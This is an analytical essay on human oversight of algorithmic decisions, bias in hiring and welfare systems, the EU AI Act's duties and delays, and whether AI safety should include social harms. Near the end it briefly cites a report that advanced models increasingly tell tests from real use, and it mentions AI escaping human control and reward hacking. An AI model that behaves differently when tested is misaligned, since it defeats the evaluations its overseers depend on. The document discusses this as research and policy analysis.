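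With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the same rates would mean 300 women and 400 men, a difference that chance would almost never produce. A reviewer who handles 20 applicants cannot tell a real difference from chance. Someone with 2,000 results can, but must still judge whether anything justifies the difference.

### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot perform the functions the policies give them. Green considers the policies harmful as well as ineffective, because they legitimise bad systems. An agency can answer objections to a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to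 produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit both to public review before they use the algorithm.

The argument matters for laws such as the EU AI Act, whose Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The EU's data protection supervisor, which shares part of the concern, describes many common assumptions about human monitoring of automated decision-making as overly optimistic and warns that accepting them uncritically can harm people and violate their rights (EDPS, 2025).

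The JRC and Washington experiments support Green's claim about what reviewers can do, but they do not test the claim about legitimacy, which concerns institutions. Testing that claim would require finding out whether including a human reviewer in the plans leads agencies to approve systems they would otherwise have rejected. The Dutch tax authority resembles such an agency in one respect, since an official formally decided every case its risk model selected, without knowing why the model had selected it.

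Green's argument is not a reason to remove people from the process, and the Danish results count against doing so. Women would have fared worse if Jobindex had contacted the algorithm's top candidates automatically. Wilson and colleagues also want to keep people in hiring decisions, despite what their experiment found. Green's demand for evidence is compatible with this. If a company claims that reviewers will catch unfair recommendations, it should measure how many they catch before relying on them, as an engineer would test a safety valve.

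### Training and authority

Defenders of human oversight reply that reviewers fail because organisations prepare them badly. Training is the most common suggestion, but the evidence for it is mixed. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) describe its benefits as inconsistent. In the Washington data, neither hiring experience nor knowledge of AI helped predict how people responded to the advice. The implicit association test produced only a promising trend.

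The Danish recruiters who used the algorithm's list contacted women at a more equal rate as the months passed, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters had learned the algorithm's strengths and weaknesses. But the algorithm's top recommendations also became more equal over the same period, although nobody had retrained it. Kaya and Bogers think the mix of men and women in the database may have changed. If so, this could also explain some of the recruiters' improvement.

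More authority would help a caseworker who has to defend every departure from a score, but the professionals in the JRC study were already completely free to override recommendations, and their overrides did not make the results reliably fairer. People with this authority also seem to need to be told what it is for. The interviewees asked for guidance on when to override, and an employer could, for example, tell recruiters to reject any recommendation that depends on nationality. The JRC study did not test such an instruction, so its effect is unknown.

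### Interfaces that warn about bias

A better display could raise a reviewer's sensitivity by showing information that a single case does not reveal. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that alerts the overseer to outputs that may be unfair. The idea is sensible, but the proposal is not evidence that reviewers would respond well to the alerts.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a related display in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. Forty-eight people without legal expertise granted or denied parole to fictional candidates based on adapted American criminal records. Each participant made decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias, in an order that varied between participants. The average gap between the rates at which a participant denied parole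 to Black and white candidates was 27.1 percentage points when participants decided alone, 18.8 with the recommendations, and 14.4 with the chart added. Accuracy was about 60 per cent in all three conditions.

These figures look like strong support for the display, but participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. The study recorded the size of each person's gap regardless of its direction, and such gaps shrink as the number of decisions grows, even for someone with no bias. A participant who tossed a coin for every candidate would produce these average gaps:

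| Condition | Decisions | Measured gap (points) | Expected gap from coin tosses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 | 27.3 |
| With AI | 16 | 18.8 | 19.6 |
| With AI and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 | 14.0 |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the experiment and concluded that the unequal numbers would not distort the results. The close match in the table suggests that they did. Chance could account for nearly all of the apparent improvement, although the match does not prove that the display had no effect, because people do not decide by tossing coins. Repeating the experiment with 32 decisions in every condition would easily correct the problem. Participants also found the system noticeably harder to use with the chart.

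### Independent review and monitoring of totals

A second reviewer could catch some of what the first one misses. If two people each catch 60 per cent of unfair recommendations, work independently, and can each order an override, together they catch 84 per cent, or 42 of the 50 in the earlier example. They also overturn about 180 sound recommendations, compared with 95 for one reviewer. If both reviewers see the same score and make the same mistakes, they catch no more unfair recommendations than one reviewer would.

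One way to preserve reviewers' independence is to have them record their own choice before they see the recommendation. The Washington results support this order, since participants without advice chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. But the Danish recruiters read the algorithm's list before searching for themselves, and their later searches produced the most equal results. Neither study compared the two orders directly, so an organisation should try both before making either a rule.

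The case for monitoring totals is stronger. Kaya and Bogers calculated the ratio for each month and job category and found, for example, that women in the database's electrician category were contacted at only 59 per cent of the men's rate. No recruiter could have learned this from one vacancy. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's summary of its study, recommends continuous monitoring of outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own possible biases. None of these experiments showed whether people who receive such data then decide more fairly.

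Monitoring also requires data that many organisations avoid collecting. Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters could not take it into account. To measure the effect on women, Kaya and Bogers had to infer gender from first names, a method that assigned a gender in 94.5 per cent of their test cases. A company can avoid this problem by recording gender for the staff who check the totals but hiding it from the recruiters who choose candidates.

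## The EU AI Act, a safety law that also covers rights

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the largest attempt so far to bring social harms under product-safety law. It will require companies to check certain AI systems for discrimination before selling them and to design them so that people can oversee them. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards meant to explain how to meet them were late.

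### How product-safety law works

EU product-safety law sets essential requirements, which demand a result without prescribing a design. For example, a gas cooker must not let a dangerous amount of unburnt gas build up. Technical standards supply the detail, such as how soon the valve must close after the flame goes out. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. A manufacturer may prove that a cooker is safe in some other way, but if it follows a standard that the EU has recognised, authorities assume that the cooker meets the requirements the standard covers. This is called a "presumption of conformity".

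Conformity assessment is the check a product must pass before sale. An independent testing organisation has to examine the design of a gas cooker, while the makers of many simpler products may do the check themselves. After sale, national authorities carry out market surveillance, which lets them inspect products, demand documents and order a recall.

This division of labour suits gas cookers because everyone agrees that an explosion is a loss. Lawmakers can safely let engineers decide how fast a valve should close.

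### From explosions to unfair refusals

The AI Act uses the same four parts to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules for AI systems cover those it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that other EU law already regulates, such as AI in a surgical robot. It can also be high-risk because of its purpose, if that purpose is among the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which mainly endanger people's rights. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example. The Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

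The Act treats discrimination as a threat to rights, not to safety. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the Act's definition of a safety component, and the revised definition mentions only danger to the health and safety of people or property. A hiring program that unfairly rejects women therefore threatens a right, but its maker has to manage that threat with much the same procedures as the maker of a surgical robot. Lawmakers could use the methods of safety engineering without deciding how broadly to define safety.

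The check before sale is weaker, however. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems such as face recognition may need an independent assessor. A company that sells hiring software assesses its own product. If it has misunderstood what discrimination is, people outside the company might not notice until applicants have been unfairly denied interviews.

### A hiring program under Articles 9 and 10

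Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to choose whom to interview. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer. The software company trained the program on the CVs of past employees and the ratings their managers gave them.

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the program's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must also update this assessment with what it learns once customers are using the program. One foreseeable risk is that the program ranks people with career breaks too low, which would harm more women than men. A foreseeable misuse is that a busy supermarket rejects everyone outside the top 50 without reading their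 applications.

Article 9 sets an order of remedies much like the hierarchy of controls in workplace safety. The provider must first eliminate or reduce each risk through design, as far as technically feasible, perhaps by training the program on a fairer measure of performance than managers' ratings. Measures to control the remaining risk come next, and information and training for the deployer come last. The provider must also test the program against metrics and thresholds it set in advance, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. The article does not specify how large a difference between men and women would be acceptable, so in practice the provider makes the first judgement.

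Article 10, which covers data, requires providers to consider their assumptions about what the data measure, according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. The software company would have to consider that it is treating a manager's rating as a measure of ability. A similar exercise might have exposed the problem with the American hospital score that used spending as a proxy for illness.

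The provider must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where the system's outputs influence later inputs, and take appropriate measures against those biases. If the supermarket hires only people the program ranks highly, and the provider then retrains the program on those employees, the new data will contain no evidence that the rejected applicants could have done the job. The data must also suit the place and the people, so CVs from Paris offices may be unsuitable for supermarket jobs in rural Poland.

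To compare ethnic groups, the provider needs to know applicants' ethnic origin, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added in place of a narrower rule, lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. Providers must restrict access to the data, must not share it with other parties, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

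The deletion rule works for a bias that does not return once it is corrected. In Amsterdam, the bias in the welfare-fraud model changed direction after the developers had corrected it. A provider that had deleted its data after the first correction would have to collect them again to find the next bias.

The earlier rule covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems, so the supermarket may now compare its own interview rates by ethnic group if it meets the same conditions. But the article expressly imposes no duty on deployers to do so.

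### What recruiters must be able to do

Article 14 requires the provider to design the program so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must enable the supermarket's recruiters, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the program can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias
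- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the program
- interrupt the program so that it stops in a safe state

The Joint Research Centre's experiment with recruiters and bankers showed that letting people override a system does not guarantee fair decisions. Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification. EU or national lawmakers may waive this rule if they consider two checks disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a mistake can lead to an innocent person being detained.

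Article 26 sets out the supermarket's own duties. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the supermarket must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the program, manage the data that go into it, keep logs for at least six months, and report risks and incidents. It must tell applicants that it uses AI to help make decisions about them. It must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

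Only the provider has an explicit duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, although the deployer controls many of its causes. The software company, as provider, designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the supermarket, as deployer, decides how many applications a recruiter must read in an hour and whether recruiters have to justify an override to a manager. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that Article 26 implies a matching duty for deployers. This reading is reasonable, but courts cannot test it until the article applies.

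Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, the same paper also rejects the interpretation that a provider can meet its duty just by displaying a warning about people's tendency to trust computers. Such a warning would be easy to add but might have no effect. The paper also warns against the opposite mistake of designing the program so that recruiters override it too readily, a danger the Act does not name.

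Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, examine whether the Act's rules on oversight support fairness. They identify three ways a person can make an AI-assisted decision fairer: correcting bias, being answerable for the result, and responding with empathy to someone's circumstances. A recruiter might, for example, learn that an applicant took a career break to care for a dying parent. Corrêa and colleagues find that the Act only partly supports these aims, because it lacks rules on how an organisation should arrange oversight and how long it should last. The Act mentions fairness only five times and never defines it in its binding text.

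### Automation bias without a right answer

An authority that wanted to fine a provider for neglecting automation bias would struggle to prove that the bias had occurred. A recruiter who accepts a bad recommendation may have agreed with it for their own reasons, so one decision proves little. Examining many decisions helps only if somebody knows which recommendations were wrong.

Suppose two recruiters each receive 100 recommendations, ten of which are wrong, and each accepts 90. The first reads every application carefully, while the second rejects ten recommendations at random. On average, their results would be:

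| | Careful recruiter | Inattentive recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Sound recommendations accepted | 90 | 81 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | 9 |
| Sound recommendations rejected | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 10 | 1 |
| All recommendations accepted | 90 | 90 |

The employer can see only the last row, because it never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done the job.

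The provider, the deployer and a court could each judge the fairness of the same decision by a different standard. A provider might promise that its program selects every group at a rate at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. That promise does not bind the recruiter using the program, who has to protect applicants' rights under EU discrimination law, and courts have relied more on context and intuition than on statistics in applying that law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that expert testimony is the only workable evidence for now. An expert could examine what the provider told recruiters about automation bias, and check time stamps for decisions made too quickly to allow any reading.

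Employers could get better evidence by creating cases with a known answer. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine, to measure how many the staff miss. The supermarket could add invented applications with plainly wrong recommendations and count how many of those recommendations its recruiters accept.

This would work less well for discrimination, which may not be visible in any single application. The supermarket could instead show two groups of recruiters the same pairs of equally good applicants, with the recommendations reversed for one group. If each group tended to choose the applicants recommended to it, the program would be influencing the recruiters, though the test would not show how much influence is too much.

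### Who must assess the effect on rights

Before first using a high-risk system, some deployers must also assess how it could affect fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or price life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The Commission's *Recital 96* page mentions education, health care, social services, housing and the administration of justice as areas where private organisations may provide public services.

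| Deployer and use | Must it assess the effect on rights? |
|---|---|
| A supermarket chain ranks job applicants | No |
| A city council ranks job applicants with the same program | Yes |
| A bank ranks job applicants | Normally no |
| A bank scores people who apply for loans | Yes |
| A city scores people who claim welfare | Yes |

A biased program can harm an applicant as much at the supermarket as at the council, so the duty to assess does not depend only on how severe the harm is. National law could narrow this gap, because the Act lets member states protect workers more strictly. This rule appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

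The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those people, and the arrangements for human oversight. It must also explain what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. This resembles a hazard analysis, but the deployer does not have to measure error rates for each group. Article 27 also does not set a level of risk at which the deployer must abandon the system. Recital 96 suggests involving representatives of the people affected, but recitals are not binding.

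The deployer sends its results to the market surveillance authority. The Omnibus lets the deployer reuse relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires. This saves work, but a careless deployer might assume that a privacy analysis also covers discrimination.

If Article 27 had applied to the Dutch benefits office in 2013, officials would have had to assess which parents its model put at risk and how those parents could complain. They might have noticed that these parents included people without Dutch nationality. A good assessment would also have described the all-or-nothing rule that turned small mistakes into large debts, but it could not have repealed the rule.

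### Whether a standard can set a tolerance for discrimination

Critics of the Act's approach object that rights can't be treated like engineering tolerances, because each person has a right not to suffer discrimination, whatever the average. An engineer can specify a shaft 20 millimetres wide, give or take 0.02, and any shaft within those limits is acceptable. Suppose a standard allowed a hiring program to select women at 80 per cent of the men's rate. If 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women applied, the program could select 400 men and 320 women for interview and still pass. Selecting women at the men's rate would have given 80 more of them an interview.

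The objection also concerns who sets the limit on unequal treatment. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which types or degrees of unequal treatment are unacceptable, and that standards are unlikely to settle all such questions. Any answer in the standards would come from unelected technical committees with no special authority on equality, whereas parliaments and courts normally decide what counts as discrimination.

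These are good reasons not to use a standard to declare a particular gap harmless. But ordinary safety standards also contain moral choices. Allowing a valve several seconds to close, for example, means accepting some risk that a person will get hurt. Discrimination law involves weighing too, since an employer may use a strength test that more women than men fail if the job really requires heavy lifting and the test is proportionate.

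Without a standard, the provider, which profits from the sale, would make the first decision alone, because Article 9 obliges it to choose thresholds before it tests the program. Judges would hear only the cases that rejected applicants managed to bring.

It would be better if standards specified how to measure differences between groups and the law determined which differences are acceptable. A standard could require providers to report selection and error rates for each group, with the sample size and margin of error. Following the standard should not protect the supermarket from a discrimination claim, because the presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act's requirements.

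Supporters of the Act reply that without such rules, many organisations would never make the assessment. Discrimination law already applies to hiring, but a rejected applicant first has to suspect discrimination and rarely knows how the program treated anyone else. The European Commission considers existing law insufficient partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. The Dutch tax authority used its model for more than six years without checking whether it discriminated. Amsterdam tested its model without the Act, so a legal duty is not the only possible motive. But its welfare applicants depended on the city choosing to run the test.

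Article 77 of the Act also lets equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights obtain the resulting records through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer if necessary. This could help an equality body investigate a pattern of discrimination that no single applicant could prove. It is still unknown whether the compulsory assessments will be thorough or will only meet the formal requirements.

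The objection about tolerances is weaker when lawmakers can define a harm precisely. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider may not sell a system intended for this purpose, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such images unless the provider has built in reasonable and adequate safeguards. Foreseeable misuse and safeguards are familiar ideas in safety engineering, and here they apply to a social harm. The approach is workable because the person in the image either consented or did not, whereas there is no such simple test for an unequal selection rate.

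### The delay and the missing standards

The duties for hiring systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026).

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, traces the delay in the standards. The Commission requested them from CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, but the two organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management (how a provider organises and checks its work), appeared in October 2026. Those on risk management, bias and human oversight were still in development. A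 company preparing a hiring program now has the text of the articles but no agreed way to show that it complies.

In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, the convenor of the working group on data standards, explains why the group did not standardise the rule on using sensitive data to detect bias. The rule permits this use under certain conditions but does not require it, and the committee had little earlier work or specialist knowledge to draw on. Its members did not know how to turn a phrase such as "strictly necessary" into a technical specification. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guide to Article 14, which covers human oversight, but a national guide does not give providers a presumption of conformity.

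The delay could have lasting effects because the Act largely exempts older systems. A high-risk system on the market before the duties apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model. If the software company sells one copy of its hiring program in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to new customers. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design stays the same, but the supermarket has no such deadline. Companies update software often, so how long the exemption lasts will often depend on whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change.

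The Omnibus also weakened the general duty to teach staff about AI. Providers and deployers previously had to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about it. They must now take measures to help staff learn, but do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Article 26 will still require overseers to have the necessary competence and training, but only from the postponed date.

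Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus gave the EU more time but made mostly cosmetic changes. Whether the Act overregulates is still open because the duties have been postponed, so no provider has yet had to bear the full cost of complying with them and no applicant has benefited from them.

### Machines that protect workers

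The Omnibus moves machinery to a part of the Act's product list where most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The change is meant to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. Cars were already in that part of the list, so even after 2028 the Act will not directly impose most of the high-risk duties on a test car like Uber's.

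In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the European trade union leaders Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to the change. They imagine a forklift truck whose AI should brake for people but fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The AI Act has rules on data, bias and record-keeping that would help prevent or explain such a failure, while the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent rules for AI yet. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. Ståhl and Romani argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee.

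The delay matters less than they suggest, because the high-risk duties for AI in other products also begin only in August 2028. A better reason for concern is that the Commission must express the new rules as health and safety requirements. A forklift that detects short workers less reliably endangers their lives, so a rule against that bias is clearly a health and safety requirement. But a safety system might stop a machine whenever it fails to recognise the operator's face, and fail more often for workers with darker skin. Those workers would not be hurt, but they would produce less and might lose pay. It is less clear that a health and safety requirement would cover this bias.

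### The British comparison

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026 by parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes the existing law as "patchy and confused". Laws on discrimination, data protection and particular sectors cover some AI systems, and many regulators deal with some of the harms, but no single body coordinates them. As a result, some people harmed by AI cannot get redress. The committee includes the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections. It heard about systems that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and others that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities.

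The committee also criticises how easily large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to find faults. A British supermarket that bought the hiring program could face this problem, whereas the AI Act will make the software company responsible for examining the data and designing for oversight. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. It calls for an AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for others.

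Until December 2027, a job applicant in Lyon whom a program unfairly rejects will depend mainly on discrimination and data protection law, as in Leeds. After that, the applicant in Lyon will also be able to rely on the AI Act, unless the same version of the program was on the market before then.

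## The dispute over whether social harms belong to safety

The EU AI Act classes discrimination as a threat to rights but requires companies to manage it with the procedures of safety law. Outside the Act, whether an organisation counts discrimination as a "safety" issue often determines who looks for it and what happens if they find it. When a company's safety policy covers a harm, managers may have to hold back a product because of it. Other harms may go to reviewers who cannot order a change, and Rismani and colleagues heard about some such reviewers in their interviews. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, add that the boundaries of a research field affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult.

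Some people want AI safety to cover discrimination and other social harms. Others would reserve the term for catastrophes, such as a pandemic started with AI's help or an AI system escaping human control.

### People who are rare in the data

Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, looked for a definition of safety that would suit every branch of engineering. It has two parts. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities themselves, which more knowledge could in principle reduce. Safety means reducing both. Applied to social harms, the argument runs as follows:

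1. Safety means reducing the risk and uncertainty of harmful outcomes, and an outcome is harmful if its cost to people is high enough.
2. A wrong diagnosis, loan refusal or prison sentence can cost a person that much.
3. Models help people make such decisions, and the usual way of training a model reduces only its average error.
4. Unfair decisions of this kind are therefore a safety problem, and a low average error does not solve it.

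The third premise follows from arithmetic, since a low overall error rate can hide a much higher one in a small group. If a model's overall error rate is *e* and a group makes up a share *s* of the cases, the group's error rate can be as high as *e* ÷ *s*, up to a limit of 100 per cent. Suppose a model makes 200 errors in 10,000 test cases, a rate of 2 per cent, and 50 of the cases come from a small minority. The minority's share is 0.5 per cent, so the formula gives 400 per cent, which is above the limit. The model could therefore be wrong about all 50 cases and still have an overall error rate of 2 per cent.

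Testing the minority separately keeps its results from being averaged with everyone else's, but its error rate remains uncertain. If the model made no errors in those 50 cases, its true error rate for the group could still be 5.8 per cent, because a model with that rate would get all 50 right about one time in 20.

Training has a similar gap, because where a model has seen few or no examples, its output depends on the assumptions built into the method. For example, a straight line fitted to the doses of a medicine that suited patients aged 20 to 70 also gives a dose for a three-year-old, but the adults' records can't show whether that dose is safe. Adding a million more adults would improve the line's average accuracy but would not solve this problem.

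Varshney suggests that a model should decline to decide when it is unsure and pass the case to a person. Developers usually have the model do this when a case lies close to the boundary between two answers. For rare cases, however, distance from the boundary is a poor guide to whether the model is right, so Varshney would send every case with a rare combination of characteristics to a person. This would protect unusual applicants only if the reviewers were good at the job, and the experiments with recruiters and bankers give little reason to assume they would be. Members of small minorities would also wait longer for a decision.

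Another of Varshney's proposals treats equality as a safety factor, like the spare strength of a bridge, by limiting the ratio of a protected group's losses to everyone else's. The paper's formula needs two corrections. It sets a minimum of four fifths, which suits a ratio of benefits such as job offers, but a ratio of losses needs a maximum, such as five quarters. It also compares total losses instead of losses per person, so a badly treated group can look well treated because it is small. A group that makes up a tenth of the population and suffers twice everyone else's error rate would score only 0.22.

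The weakest part of the argument is the threshold for how serious an outcome must be to count as a safety issue. Varshney counts medical diagnosis, lending and sentencing as applications where safety is paramount, and speech transcription and the choice of news stories as ones where it matters much less. But a transcription error is serious for a caller who has no other way to claim a benefit. The threshold also applies to single outcomes, so it could miss a slight disadvantage that a job applicant meets at 40 employers in a row. Varshney's definition doesn't rule out discrimination as a type of harm, but someone still has to judge which cases are serious enough, and people disagree about that.

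### Reliable models in harmful systems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper that shaped the field's early research, focused on preventing accidents in machine-learning systems. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, say that such an accident is usually understood as an unanticipated departure from what the designers intended. They object that few studies of these problems start from real deployments and disasters. The American hospital score shows why studying real deployments matters, because it harmed patients while working exactly as its designers intended.

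Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, develops the point from Leveson's work on safety engineering:

1. Whether a system harms anyone depends on how the model, its users, the organisation's rules and the surroundings interact.
2. Nobody can therefore establish safety by examining or improving the model alone.
3. Discrimination and failed oversight arise from the same interactions.
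4. Safety work should therefore cover them.

Dobbe argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A government that persecutes a minority can use a perfectly accurate face recognition system to find its victims. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

The first two premises are sound, as the Warsaw crash showed. But they concern the causes of a loss, and the dispute is about which outcomes count as losses. A nuclear regulator can examine a plant's managers, training and procedures while counting only deaths, injuries and contamination as losses. Dobbe's conclusion also requires the premise that unequal treatment is itself a loss. Leveson and Thomas's definition supplies this premise if the people affected count as stakeholders. They must be included in the face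 recognition example, because the persecuting government gets what it wants and so suffers no loss.

Dobbe also calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because engineers can set safety requirements only for a particular use. This goes too far, since a developer can reduce some hazards in every use, for example by preventing a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent. But it is a reasonable warning about bias. A preference for one dialect may be harmless when a model writes a novel and discriminatory when it scores job interviews, so the developer cannot certify the model as fair for all its users.

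### All harm from AI, but not only by engineering

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the term "AI safety" to cover all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They accept that many researchers do not use it that way. They ask which concept would work best, and judge each candidate by whether it explains what existing safety research has in common and whether using it would reduce harm.

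1. The best concept of AI safety both unifies the field's research and helps to reduce harm.
2. A concept limited to catastrophe leaves out much accepted research, because most technical work studies present models and applies to harms of every size.
3. A limit on the kinds of harm or method leads people to neglect projects that would prevent more harm.
4. The best concept therefore covers all harm from AI.

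They support the second premise with an example. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what its training data contained. They want research on both kinds of problem to appear at the same conferences and companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

The third premise is less secure. It rests on a comparison of three imaginary research communities, and the one with the wide concept of safety is almost bound to come out best, because its members choose projects purely by how much harm they expect to prevent. Real funders also favour results they can measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves point out that work on existing systems is easier to do and to assess, so a wide field might drift towards modest, measurable harms and neglect a more serious one.

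They also refuse to define AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because that would exclude philosophical work on whether an intelligent system would seek power regardless of its goals, and policy work such as licensing rules for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The objection is only partly right about policy, since Leveson's version of safety engineering includes management, law and the licensing of critical systems. It is right about conceptual work, because a hazard analysis cannot determine which losses it should consider. Engineers can therefore apply their methods to discrimination without claiming that AI safety consists of those methods.

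Even the wide concept of safety does not fully cover some questions. If a software company secretly set a city's welfare rules and happened to set good ones, residents could still ask what right it had to do so. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this a matter of power and legitimacy. They also hold that explaining a decision can be valuable even if it prevents no future harm, and that accountability aims mainly at justice for people who have already suffered. Compensation for the Dutch parents is an example, since it cannot undo their years in debt.

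An STPA team could bring some of these matters back into its analysis by listing "an official judges people by their nationality" as a loss. But a team that treats this wrong as one loss among many may accept it in exchange for efficiency, and someone with a right to equal treatment can object to making that trade-off at all. Even after a good hazard analysis, a company may still owe people an explanation, an apology or a say in the decision.

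### Catastrophe first

The best-known argument for a narrow scope starts from severity:

1. An AI catastrophe could kill or disempower far more people than discrimination harms.
2. It could happen within a few years.
3. Money and skilled researchers are scarce.
4. "Safety" should therefore mean preventing catastrophe.

In a 2023 interview, Max Tegmark called extinction "not something in the very distant future" and said other problems would stop mattering once everyone was dead. Tegmark cofounded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said the same year that the prospect of machines replacing humans as the leading intelligence was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Silva and Oduro (2026) quote both remarks in *Whose Safety?* when they criticize this ranking.

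If the first three premises are true, they are good reasons to spend heavily on preventing catastrophe. Even a 1 per cent chance of an event that kills a billion people amounts to an expected loss of 10 million lives. It is harder to estimate how much another researcher could reduce that figure, but the reduction would not have to be large to justify the spending.

The conclusion does not follow, however, because the premises support giving some work priority, while the conclusion is about how to define safety. A hospital treats a cardiac arrest before a broken wrist without denying that the wrist needs medical care. Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a similar reply. Under their broad concept of safety, work on catastrophe loses its automatic priority but still comes first if it would prevent the most harm. They suspect that it would not, but this claim is much less convincing because they do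 not estimate how much harm each kind of work prevents.

The two kinds of failure can also share a cause. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini note, people who argue that advanced AI could turn against humans often cite existing systems that learned the wrong behaviour because developers had rewarded the wrong thing. Such a reward is a proxy for what the developers wanted, just as spending was a proxy for illness. The skill of finding bad proxies in hospital software is therefore useful elsewhere.

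The overlap has limits. Once researchers had the hospital's records, they could measure the bias, because the score worked the same way whether or not anyone was testing it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability may go undetected. Fixing the hospital score would have taught researchers little about that problem. This is a good reason to employ specialists in catastrophic risk, but they can work in the same field as specialists in discrimination.

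### Focus, disagreement and existing law

Three other arguments would leave social harms to someone else.

| Concern | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | A team can set clear limits and tests for only a few harms; a wide definition covers almost everything | Safety teams should leave social harms out |
| Disagreement | Engineers need to know what counts as a loss; people agree about injury but not about fairness | Politics and the courts should deal with fairness |
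| Existing law | Discrimination is already illegal; institutions should not duplicate one another's work | Safety institutions need not cover it |

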